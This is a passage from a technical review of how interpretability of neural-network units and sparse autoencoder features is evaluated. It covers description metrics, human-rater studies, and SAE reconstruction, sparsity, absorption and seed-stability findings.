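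In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) had already objected to the usual cut-off for IoU, which counts only the top 0.5% of activations as active. When they lowered the cut-off, the best descriptions came from different categories of concept. They warn that a layer could look uninterpretable at the usual cut-off but interpretable at lower activations, or the reverse. IoU also tends to rise as a description gets longer, for example from "cat" to "cat or dog or fox", so comparing methods that allow different lengths is unfair.

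### Why rare units cause trouble

Most of the failures happen because the neurons fire rarely. Suppose a neuron fires on 25 of 10,000 inputs, always at the same strength. A correct description matches only those 25 inputs, while one that is too broad matches them and 25 others.

Recall is 1 for both descriptions. Accuracy, the share of inputs on which the description and the neuron agree, only drops from 1 to 0.9975, because they still agree on the 9,950 inputs where neither applies. A description that matched no inputs would also have an accuracy of 0.9975. AUC drops to about 0.999, while precision and IoU both fall to 0.5.

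Correlation falls from 1 to about 0.71. For yes-or-no lists where "yes" is rare, correlation is close to the square root of precision times recall, here √(0.5 × 1). A description that covered only half of the neuron's inputs would get about the same score, so correlation penalises descriptions that are too broad and too narrow about equally.

Oikarinen and colleagues derive how far scores fall for ideal neurons when the labels double. IoU falls by 0.5 and F1 by a third, however rare the concept is. Accuracy falls by the share of inputs that contain the concept, which approaches zero for rare concepts. For concepts in more than a tenth of inputs, almost every metric except recall detects the doubling. Real units, especially SAE features, often activate on a much smaller share of inputs.

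Spearman correlation has a different problem with rare units. Suppose the 9,975 inactive inputs in the example have slightly different activations close to zero, as the outputs of a classifier do. Spearman correlation gives the order of these inputs as much weight as the order of the 25 that matter. If a concept appears in a fraction p of inputs, even a perfect description scores at most √(3p(1 − p)), which is 0.09 here. For a neuron that fires on 5% of inputs, the maximum is 0.38. The difference between the two scores would reflect how often the neurons fire more than how good their descriptions are.

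### The trouble with top-and-random sampling

Fifty random inputs from the 10,000 would have only a 12% chance of including any on which the neuron fires, so researchers add top inputs to the sample. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a version with 25 top inputs and 25 random ones.

In the worked example, the 25 top inputs all match the broad description. The sample reveals the description's error only if at least one of the 25 extra matches is among the 25 random inputs, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.0025)²⁵, or about 6%. Otherwise, the correlation stays at 1. Even with one extra match in the sample, the correlation only falls to about 0.96, compared with 0.71 on the full data.

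The simulations match this arithmetic. Top-and-random correlation detected the doubled labels 93% of the time for concepts in one in 10 inputs, 23% for those in one in 100, and 3% for those in one in 1,000. Huang and colleagues found the same weakness in the GPT-2 scores.

Top-and-random sampling gives narrow descriptions lower scores than ordinary correlation does. A description that matches only 12 of the neuron's 25 active inputs scores 0.69 on all 10,000 inputs but 0.56 on the top-and-random sample, where half the inputs are active. The sampling therefore raises scores for context-dependent units whose descriptions are too broad, and lowers them for polysemantic units whose descriptions name one meaning. It could have moved the GPT-2 averages in either direction.

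Bricken and colleagues also used top-and-random sampling to score SAE features, with Spearman correlation. This sampling could distort a comparison between neurons and SAE features if one group fires more often than the other. For example, suppose one unit fires on 10% of inputs and another on 0.1%, and each has a description twice as broad as it should be. Their Pearson correlations are 0.67 and 0.71 on all inputs, but about 0.90 and 1 on a typical sample of 25 top and 25 random inputs. The sampling inflates both scores and widens the gap between them from 0.04 to 0.10. This effect could change the result of a close comparison, but it is too small to explain a large difference between two groups of units.

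Oversampling the top inputs doesn't cause this bias if each sampled input is weighted by the number of inputs it represents. In the worked example, each random input would represent 399 others. The estimated number of matches would be right on average, but results would vary widely from sample to sample. Most samples would still contain no extra match and give a correlation of 1. In a sample with one extra match, that match would count as about 400, and the correlation would be about 0.24.

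The follow-up study reduces this noise by choosing inputs more carefully. SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, first gives a rough estimate of whether each image contains the concept. The method is then more likely to select images for which the product of the neuron's activation and SigLIP's estimate, each measured relative to its average, is large in magnitude. Human raters label the selected images, and the calculation corrects for each image's chance of selection. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this needed about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling for the same accuracy.

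They then used it to compare five ways of describing neurons, on 100 neurons from each of two vision models, at a total cost of $720. Average correlations ranged from about 0.07 to 0.24, depending on the model, the description method and how they combined the raters' answers. The method from *Linear Explanations* scored highest. Two recent methods based on language models did no better than simpler ones. The researchers attribute this partly to the two methods' reliance on top examples, which leads to descriptions that are too specific. Two of the researchers had also devised the *Linear Explanations* method. It was the only one of the five designed to explain the whole range of activations, so it was well suited to a score that covers that range.

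### Picking out the correct description

The sanity checks compare a correct description with a damaged version of itself. In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether each metric could pick the correct description from a list of real alternatives. For an ImageNet classifier, for instance, they scored each final-layer neuron against all 1,000 class names. They ranked every pair of neuron and description by its score and measured how consistently the correct pairs came first. A result of 1 means that every correct pair outranked every incorrect one, and random guessing gives a result near 0. Oikarinen and colleagues report in their summary that the experiment covered more than a million pairs.

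Correlation had the highest average score over ten set-ups (0.877), followed by cosine similarity (0.867), AUPRC (0.841), F1 and IoU (both 0.814), and precision (0.804). Recall averaged 0.672, top-and-random correlation 0.661, and Spearman correlation 0.085. Top-and-random sampling raised Spearman correlation to 0.342, probably because it removes most of the inactive inputs whose ranks would otherwise dominate. Bricken and colleagues therefore had some reason to combine this sampling with Spearman correlation, although the result was still poor.

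A metric that favours broad descriptions does little harm if there are no broad descriptions to choose from. In one image classifier, when the list of possible descriptions contained only the 1,000 ImageNet classes, recall scored 0.999 and top-and-random correlation did equally well. The researchers then added 400 broader categories, along with units that represent them. Recall dropped to 0.083 and top-and-random correlation to 0.437, while correlation stayed at 0.940. A language model writing its own descriptions can always choose a broader phrase, so the result with broader categories is the better guide to how these metrics would behave in automated interpretability.

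Correlation's lead is less secure when the concept labels are uncertain. In all three image-classifier set-ups where SigLIP supplied the labels, AUPRC came first and correlation second. Most automated evaluations rely on a model's labels, so AUPRC may be at least as good a choice for them.

### How far the tests reach

Cosine similarity passes both checks but is still unreliable. When the researchers added 1 to every activation of the bird model's concept neurons, cosine similarity's result in the ranking experiment dropped from 0.90 to 0.04, while no other metric's result changed. The shift makes no real difference to a hidden neuron, because the next layer can cancel it by adjusting a constant. The researchers therefore recommend correlation over cosine similarity. They describe both checks as necessary for a good metric, but neither measures whether repeating the evaluation would give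 the same score.

A metric that fails a check can still be useful. Some evaluations generate images from a description, such as "dog", and compare the neuron's response to them with its response to ordinary images. Some of the ordinary images also contain dogs, but the evaluation counts them as having none. A metric that is insensitive to missing labels is the sensible choice here. Researchers can pair it with a metric that has the opposite bias, as Huang and colleagues did when they combined precision and recall into F1. Oikarinen and colleagues tried other pairs and found, for example, that AUC passes both tests when combined with a version of itself that swaps the roles of the neuron and the concept.

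Real descriptions don't go wrong at random, so the researchers repeated the extra-labels test with broader categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. Correlation fell for 99.6% of neurons and recall for none, essentially the same as with random labels. But top-and-random correlation fell for 70%, up from 47% with random labels on the same neurons, and AUC fell for 52%, up from 17%. The researchers call the two sets of results essentially the same, but adding random labels may exaggerate how often top-and-random correlation and AUC would miss a real mistake.

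The results are also less certain for hidden neurons, which researchers most want to describe, because nobody knows their correct descriptions. For the two sets of hidden neurons in the sanity checks, the researchers used whichever class label had the highest IoU with the neuron. IoU then passed almost perfectly on both sets, but this is weak evidence in its favour, because any damage to a label chosen for its high IoU is likely to lower the IoU. The ranking experiment avoided this problem by leaving out hidden neurons, but the researchers caution that final-layer neurons may be systematically different.

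Both experiments assume that each neuron has a correct concept. A polysemantic neuron can fit this assumption if its description lists all its meanings, as in "water or river". A neuron that responds to a visual pattern with no name has no correct description to damage, so the tests can't show how a metric would score descriptions of it. The tests also cover only what makes a unit fire. Oikarinen and colleagues consider a unit's effect on the output equally important, and say that descriptions of that effect may need different evaluation methods.

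## Human raters judging neurons and learned features

Researchers can also judge a unit by showing people its examples and testing whether they can make sense of them, without scoring a written description. Bricken and colleagues did this in 2023 to compare SAE features with neurons from the same small model.

### The 14-point rubric

Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, did all the rating, without knowing which units were features and which were neurons. For each unit, Jermyn looked at text from across its range of activations and at the tokens it most strongly promotes in the model's output, formed one interpretation from both, and then gave points as follows.

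| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the tokens with high activation fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the promoted output tokens fit it | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens don't fit, whether the size of the effect separates them from those that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The ranges add up to 15, but the highest possible total is 14. A unit with full marks for its promoted tokens has no ill-fitting ones, so it can't get the extra point for separating them.

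Jermyn scored 412 bands of activation from 162 features and neurons, rating each band separately because rating only the top examples measures only recall. The median score was 12 for feature bands and 0 for neurons, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Weak activations fitted the interpretations less well than strong ones. The researchers think this may mean that some features point in slightly the wrong direction.

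A unit can score at most 11 points if its inputs make perfect sense but its effect on the output makes none. This limit helped distinguish the trained model's features from those of a copy with shuffled weights. The copy's SAE features fell into two groups, one scoring 0 and one scoring higher, but even the higher group scored below the trained model's features, partly because shuffled weights leave no sensible output effects to find.

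The neurons' median score of 0 is harder to interpret. It means that Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about the typical neuron, which left the other items with nothing to measure. A neuron could get a 0 because it has no pattern, because it has five, or because it has one that the rater missed. Anthropic researchers reopened the question in 2026.

The study also had only one rater, who was on the team that trained the SAE. The blinding may have been imperfect, since features were inactive on about 88% of tokens in random text and neurons on 54%, which could have let the rater tell some of them apart. The team also left out 292 features that fire on fewer than one token in a million, almost none of which seemed interpretable. These were about 7% of the features that fire at all, so including them would probably have changed the median little. These weaknesses don't easily explain a gap of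 12 points out of 14, at least if the scores are taken as a measure of what one careful reader could understand.

### Choosing between two images

An interpretation can feel convincing and still be wrong, so some researchers ask people to predict what a unit will do. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested people this way on channels of the image classifier InceptionV1. A channel applies one detector at every position in an image, and the researchers averaged its response over the whole image.

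In each trial, participants saw nine images that activate a channel strongly on one side of the screen and nine that activate it least on the other. Between them were two new photographs, one from each extreme, and participants had to pick the one that activates the channel strongly. They were right 92% of the time with photographs as the reference images, 82% with synthetic images from feature visualization, and close to chance (50%) with no reference images. People with experience of such networks did no better than people without it. The researchers had made the task as easy as they could, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical result. They also say they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer.

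*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the same task to test 767 units from nine image models. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed every quality check. The models ranged in size from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

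The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%, but participants scored about 80% on every model when the references were photographs. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest, and the newest designs did worse. The researchers concluded that neither size, more data, nor better performance makes individual units easier to understand.

They also found that the scores depended heavily on using extreme images. For two models, they repeated the experiment with query photographs from around the 99th percentile of activation instead of the very top. Scores dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic. The units people understood best in the original, easier version were not reliably the best understood in the harder one. A score of 80% in the easier version therefore shows only that people can recognise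 what a unit does at its extremes.

### Getting the answer by elimination

Participants can also choose correctly without understanding the unit. If the weakly activating images show corn, and so does one of the two query photographs, the other photograph is probably the answer. Three participants in the 2020 study said the weakly activating images were important to their decisions.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about what the unit responds to. Participants would have scored 50% if the task measured only understanding, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 (2,480 trials with 62 people) and 53.6% on ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials with 46 people). The real chance level is therefore above 50% and differs between models.

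This undermines comparisons between models. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. But ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above its own, so the order reverses. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly defines an explanation's usefulness as the chance of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the chance without it.

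The reversal depends on that choice, though. Suppose that people always answer correctly when they understand a unit, and otherwise do only as well as the baseline. The share of trials on which they understand the unit is then

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

This comes to 0.575 for ResNet-50 and 0.569 for ViT-B/32, practically a tie. The control experiment is good evidence that ResNet-50's lead was not real, but weaker evidence that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable.

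Some of the same researchers had already tried to block the shortcut. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) chose weakly activating images that showed the same kinds of object as the strongly activating ones, so that participants could not find the answer from the object category alone. They compared neurons with directions from non-negative matrix factorization, which, like an SAE, rebuilds a layer's activity from learned directions. Their three experiments had 481 participants in total.

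Without the control, participants scored 83.5% for ResNet50's learned directions and 78.8% for its neurons. With the control, they scored 85.1% and 76.2%, so the shortcut may have hidden part of the learned directions' advantage. On VGG16, an older classifier, the controlled scores were 81.5% for learned directions and 77.1% for neurons. Scores were similar for the two networks' neurons but higher for ResNet50's learned directions than for VGG16's.

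The researchers think their control only partly succeeded. The comparison also somewhat favours the learned directions, because for each neuron the method learned ten directions from the 300 images that activated the neuron most, and the study used the one that was most often the strongest on those images. Still, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* similarly found that neurons in AlexNet, another image classifier, were less interpretable than principal components, the directions along which a layer's activity varies most.

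### Pointing and describing

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* replaces the forced choice with tasks that don't give raters a wrong option to eliminate. It compares six image models. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which train on broad data for use in many tasks, and are about the size of ViT-B. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text.

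The researchers trained an SAE on the final layer of each model, so that no model would be penalized for having polysemantic neurons. They then took one photograph from each of 559 categories and, for each model, picked the three SAE features that contributed most to its classification of each photograph. This gave between 545 and 1,305 distinct features per model. Choosing features this way is fairer than choosing them at random, because every model classifies the same photographs.

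For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heatmaps showing where it fires in those photographs. Some participants clicked where in a new photograph they expected the feature to fire, which tests what the researchers call localizability. Others wrote a short description and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. The researchers used CLIP to measure how well a description matched the nine photographs (plausibility), and a text model to measure how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were (agreement). They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

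To score a click, let p be the percentile, between 0 and 1, of the clicked point on the new photograph's heatmap, and m the percentile of the heatmap's average value. Then:

score = 0.5 × p / m, if p is less than m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

A click on a point of average value scores 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance. The table gives the median results, with localizability as a percentage.

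| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localizability | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| Plausibility | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| Agreement | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models on localizability, plausibility and agreement. The gaps in plausibility are more meaningful than they look because even unrelated descriptions score 0.19. Six other scoring models also ranked ViT-B above the foundation models and SigLIP last. The localizability result is less certain, because ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4 when the researchers rescored the clicks using heatmaps from a different method. Participants who didn't understand a feature could also have done well by clicking on the main object in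 a photograph, where an important feature is likely to fire, so a control like the one for forced choice would be useful here too.

The researchers found no significant relation between interpretability and performance on three visual tasks, and concluded that the two are largely independent. But with only six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.8 in either direction to be significant. The correlations with image classification and segmentation (labelling each part of an image) were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, so a moderate trade-off is still possible.

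Locality, the degree to which a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image, correlated with interpretability at 0.82 to 0.99 across the three measures. The scoring formula can't explain this, because by itself it would give concentrated features lower scores. Random clicks would average 0.75 − 0.5m, which is 0.5 for a feature with m = 0.5 and 0.35 for a more concentrated one with m = 0.8. Models that represented similarities between broad categories more as people do also scored higher, with correlations of about 0.85 on one dataset and weaker, non-significant ones on another.

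### Which conclusions survive

The 2023 finding that more capable models are not easier to interpret also held in the 2026 study, which used different units and a different task. The 2026 study is a weaker test of the finding about size, because five of its six models are about equally large. In its only direct comparison of sizes, the larger ViT-B scored higher than ViT-S on localizability and agreement, and about the same on plausibility.

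The advantage of photographs over synthetic images probably holds up too. Borowski and colleagues also ran a version of the test with one strongly activating reference image and no weakly activating ones, so participants could not answer by elimination. They scored 73% with a photograph and 64% with a synthetic image. Small differences between individual models in forced-choice studies are much less trustworthy, since they can depend on the chance level and on whether the units are neurons or learned directions.

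### Finding the odd one out

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human raters would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. To avoid such costs, researchers have looked for automatic coherence scores that don't need a description of the unit. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), for example, converts a unit's examples into numerical representations of their meaning. It uses these to estimate how clear and how polysemantic the unit is, and checks the estimates against human perception in user studies.

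For language models, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used an odd-one-out test. The judge sees five short passages, four that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to find the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The four activating passages come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, so the test can measure how coherent the feature is at different activation strengths.

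The researchers served as the human raters themselves, judging 56 SAE features from SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. They identified the intruder passage 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

Language models were good substitutes for human raters. Per-feature scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a correlation of 0.84 with the human scores, while those from Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, had a correlation of 0.64. On a smaller set of 40 features, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and Claude's had correlations of 0.86 and 0.69 with theirs. These figures may understate the agreement, because each human score in the main comparison rests on only 10 to 20 trials, and chance alone could easily shift a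 typical feature's score by 12 percentage points. The language models mostly rated features as less interpretable than people did, which suggests that they weren't relying on obscure patterns that people can't see.

Scores based on written descriptions agreed less with the human results. The correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, where a language model judges whether marked tokens activate the feature, and 0.50 for detection, where it judges whole passages. Some of this gap comes from differences between the tasks, and some probably comes from poor descriptions. A version of the test that saves compute by using a small model to measure how similar the passages are reached only 0.48.

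The odd-one-out test can miss polysemanticity. For example, a feature might fire equally often on French and on chess moves, but always more strongly on French. If its activations are ranked by strength and split into tenths, the top five tenths are all French and the bottom five are all chess. Each trial shows four passages from a single tenth plus an intruder. The four passages always share a topic, so the feature gets a high score despite its two meanings.

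A variant of the test is better at catching such cases. All five passages activate the feature, but one comes from a different tenth of the range of activation strengths. If a feature meant the same thing at every strength, judges would do no better than chance. Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51% of the time when it came from the weakest tenth and the other passages came from the strongest. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features can't be both monosemantic and simply on or off, though some may represent something that comes in degrees.

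### Human judgement as the standard

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) defends human judgement on the grounds that many everyday categories have no exact definition. "Responds to chairs" can't be defined more precisely than "chair", so the practical approach is to measure what people recognise. Paulo and Belrose also treat human evaluation as the gold standard, and accept language-model judges only as far as they agree with people. On this view, interpretability is a relation between a unit and the people trying to understand it, so a unit that follows a regular rule is still not interpretable if nobody can grasp the rule.

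People recognise familiar things more easily, but training doesn't limit a network to familiar things. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that crowd workers may favour simple descriptions over ones that need expert knowledge. Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may score poorly partly because they have useful features that people can't easily understand. The correlation they found with human categories fits both views, since features that match those categories should be easier to understand, and any bias towards the familiar would also raise their scores.

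Forced-choice and odd-one-out tests also cover only inputs, so they can't show whether the network uses a unit. Borowski and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that easily understood units may even matter less to a network. The 2023 rubric covers output effects, but they account for only 3 of its 14 points.

The 2024 comparison of neurons and learned directions separately estimated how sensitive the classifier's output was to each unit. The learned directions mattered about as much as the neurons in ResNet50 and slightly more in VGG16, so their better human scores didn't come from choosing directions that the network ignores. However, the estimate reflects the effect of small changes to a unit, not of switching it off.

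Human judgement is therefore a reasonable standard for whether a unit is coherent, but not for whether the network uses it. People's predictions are also better evidence of coherence than their impressions. In the 2026 study, participants were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, but those features ranked last on both localizability and agreement.

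## Sparse autoencoders scored on reconstruction and sparsity

Human raters can judge a few hundred features, but an SAE can have millions, and training needs a score at every step. Researchers therefore train SAEs for accurate reconstruction and sparsity, both of which a computer can calculate. For years, most also used these two measures to compare SAEs.

### The training objective and the standard scores

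Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic objective, which training makes as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Here x is the layer's real activity, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the feature activations, which are never negative. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature activations multiplied by λ. Newer designs limit the number of active features more directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest activations on each token. A BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and sets activations below it to zero.

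Researchers report the error either as a mean square or as variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the total variance of the activity. Zhang and Wang found in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that the two measures rank 610 SAEs almost identically.

A third score, loss recovered, depends on the model's predictions. Let H be the model's loss when it predicts the next token. Then:

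loss recovered = (H with the layer zeroed − H with the reconstruction) / (H with the layer zeroed − H with the real activity)

If the loss is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the reconstruction and 5.0 with the layer zeroed, the SAE recovers 90%. Bricken and colleagues reported a score of this kind, 79%, for their small model. The score depends heavily on how much zeroing raises the loss. If zeroing raised it to 11, the same reconstruction loss of 3.2 would count as 97.5% recovered. Many SAEs work on the residual stream, the running signal that every layer reads and adds to. Zeroing it erases everything the model has computed so far, so an SAE can score close to 100% even when its reconstruction makes the model noticeably less capable.

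The usual sparsity score is L0, the average number of features active on a token. Researchers also count dead features, which never or hardly ever fire, but the count depends heavily on the definition. On about 122,000 tokens, Zhang and Wang found that almost every feature fired at least once. When they counted any feature that fired on fewer than one token in 1,000 as dead, the average share of dead features ranged from 19% to 50% across families of SAEs. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in Bricken and colleagues' training data, so a perfect detector for a slightly rarer script would count as dead by that definition.

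Letting more features fire can lower the error, so neither error nor L0 means much alone. Researchers train each design at several levels of sparsity, plot error against L0, and prefer the design with the lower curve. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this curve guided most improvements to the original SAE. They also point out that an SAE of unlimited size could in theory reach an L0 of 1 with no error, by having a separate feature for every state the layer can be in. That SAE would have the best possible curve but explain nothing, because it would be a lookup table.

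### What the objective keeps and what it drops

If all decoder directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, leaving out a concept present at strength a adds a² to the squared error. If the loss also adds a fixed penalty λ for each active feature, encoding the concept lowers the loss only when a² is greater than λ.

The L1 penalty differs slightly because it grows with the activation. Recording the concept at strength f leaves an error of (a − f)² and adds a penalty of λf. The sum is smallest when f = a − λ/2, and the feature stays off if a is below λ/2. With λ = 1, an activation of 3 becomes 2.5 and an activation of 0.4 becomes 0. TopK has no explicit penalty, but it drops every activation below the k-th largest on each token. All three methods keep strong activity and drop weak activity.

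The calculation doesn't include how later layers use the activity. In the invented example from the start, Unit A fired at strength 2 on "Monday" and Unit B fired at strength 3 on 500 tokens that no short description covers. If an SAE had a fixed penalty of 5 for encoding each unit, it would drop Unit A, which reduces the squared error by only 4, and keep Unit B, which reduces it by 9. It would do this even if the model relied on Unit A for everything it wrote about Mondays.

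Rarity also counts against a concept if the dictionary (the SAE's whole set of features) has limited room, because the total reduction in the training loss is (a² − λ) times the number of tokens. With λ = 1, this is 3 × 10 = 30 for Unit A and 8 × 500 = 4,000 for Unit B. Loss recovered does reflect how later layers use the activity, but it is an average over all tokens, so losing a concept that matters on only a few of them barely changes it.

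### Absorption

The penalty can also change what a feature means. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes how this happens when one concept implies another. For example, if a word is "short", it must start with S.

If 100 tokens start with S and 10 of them are the word "short", a dictionary with one clean feature for each concept needs 110 activations: 100 for "starts with S" and 10 for "short". If the "short" feature also writes the "starts with S" direction, the "starts with S" feature can stay off on those 10 tokens, and the total drops to 100. The reconstruction is exactly as good, so the second dictionary scores better, although its "starts with S" feature misses 10% of the cases. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

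They prove that the loss falls steadily as absorption increases. If the "short" feature takes over a fraction δ of the "starts with S" direction, the total activation in this example is 110 − 10δ, while the reconstruction error stays at zero. Their proof lets decoder directions grow longer. If directions must have length 1, the "short" feature has to fire at √2, about 1.41, to reconstruct both concepts. Full absorption then lowers total activation only to about 104, but it still gives the lowest loss.

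Description scores can easily stay high despite the problem. If words starting with S are rare in the text, a feature that fires on 90 of the 100 S words and on no others has a correlation of about √0.9, or 0.95, with the description "starts with S". The examples that activate it most strongly also all fit the description.

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model by asking Google's Gemma-2-2B for the first letters of words. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for that model, and compared its features with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples of the same model activations. One feature, with an F1 score of 0.81, seemed to detect words starting with S. It fired on most of these words in a test prompt but not on "short", where a feature for variants of that word fired instead.

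The direction of the "short" feature was only slightly aligned with the probe for S, with a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the S direction as the main feature did. Switching it off affected the model's answer far more than switching off any other feature. After the researchers removed the part of its direction that matched the probe, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the model was getting the first letter of "short" from the "short" feature.

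Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained on two other language models. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. They probably undercounted, because they included only cases where the main features stay completely off and one other feature clearly dominates the effect. In a simulation where the narrower concept appeared without the broader one 5% of the time, the broader feature still fired when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1. All the measurements on real models concern spelling, so they don't establish how often SAEs absorb concepts such as deception, where unexplained gaps in a detector would be more worrying.

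### How many features should fire

Absorption becomes more common as SAEs get sparser, so one remedy would be to let more features fire. The error–sparsity curve can't be used to determine how many, because the choice of L0 along it is a matter of preference. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value and that an SAE trained at a different L0 learns the wrong features.

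They tested this on artificial data made from 50 known concepts, of which 11 were present on average. Some concepts tended to appear together, and others tended not to. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered every concept. With an L0 of 18, some features mixed concepts, but many were correct. With an L0 of 5, every feature mixed concepts.

At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE's mixtures gave a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the 50 true directions had an error of 4.88. Anyone choosing between the two by their error at that sparsity would have rejected the correct dictionary.

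This happens because an SAE that can use only five features leaves most of the concepts on a token unexplained. A feature can recover part of what is missing if its direction leans towards concepts that usually appear with its own. It also leans away from concepts that rarely do. The researchers suggest, for example, that a feature for French poetry might end up with a meaningless negative component for Harry Potter.

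In a smaller test with a true L0 of 2, the researchers started the SAE at the correct answer and set its L0 to 1.8, and training still moved it away. They also prove that when the L0 is set below the true value, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error. SAEs that began with too low an L0 still had many wrong features after the researchers raised it to the right value, while those that began with too high an L0 recovered.

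On real models, the best L0 is harder to find because nobody knows the true concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B and tested them with sparse probing, which measures how well a few features can identify a labelled concept. Across more than 100 tasks, the SAEs did best at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so the researchers conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

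I would trust the warning about very low values more than the figure of 200.

The best L0 is different on other tests. In the absorption study, features for first letters were cleanest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 as a compromise between several measures. A single L0 may also not be correct for every feature in an SAE. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some features fired too often while others fired too rarely.

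### Other sizes and other seeds

A dictionary that is too small causes similar mixing. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, show this with an SAE that has only one feature for two concepts, one of which never appears without the other. Suppose that "starts with S" is present on every token in a sample and "short" on a fifth of them, both at strength 1. If the feature's direction is at an angle θ from "starts with S", towards "short", the average squared error is

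0.8 sin²θ + 0.2 (1 − sin 2θ)

A feature that points exactly at "starts with S" has an error of 0.20. Turning it by about 13 degrees lowers the error to 0.15, so training produces a feature that represents neither concept exactly.

Larger dictionaries have room for more concepts, but they also divide them more finely. In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found separate features for words starting with a lowercase "l" and with a capital "L". This splitting is fairly harmless, since both features are easy to recognise and some users may prefer the finer version, but the size of the dictionary then partly determines what counts as one concept. Chanin and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a second SAE, trained on the directions of the first, broke an "Einstein" feature into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

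Even two dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same data, can differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. In SAEs with 131,000 features trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs varied more across seeds than those with the L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up a layer's activity, but not a list of the features the model uses.

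This can happen when some activity has no preferred set of directions. If activity is spread evenly over a flat plane, any pair of perpendicular axes gives the same reconstruction and sparsity scores, so which pair the SAE learns depends on its starting weights. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) built an artificial case of this kind in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Their SAEs consistently found the right low-dimensional space but divided it into different features each time.

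They also make the 30% figure look less damaging. In a large study of real models, the features that reappeared across seeds carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. So a count of shared features probably overstates how much two dictionaries differ in how they represent the activity that matters. The 30% figure is still a good reason not to treat every feature in a single SAE as a part of the model.

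### Eight measures instead of two

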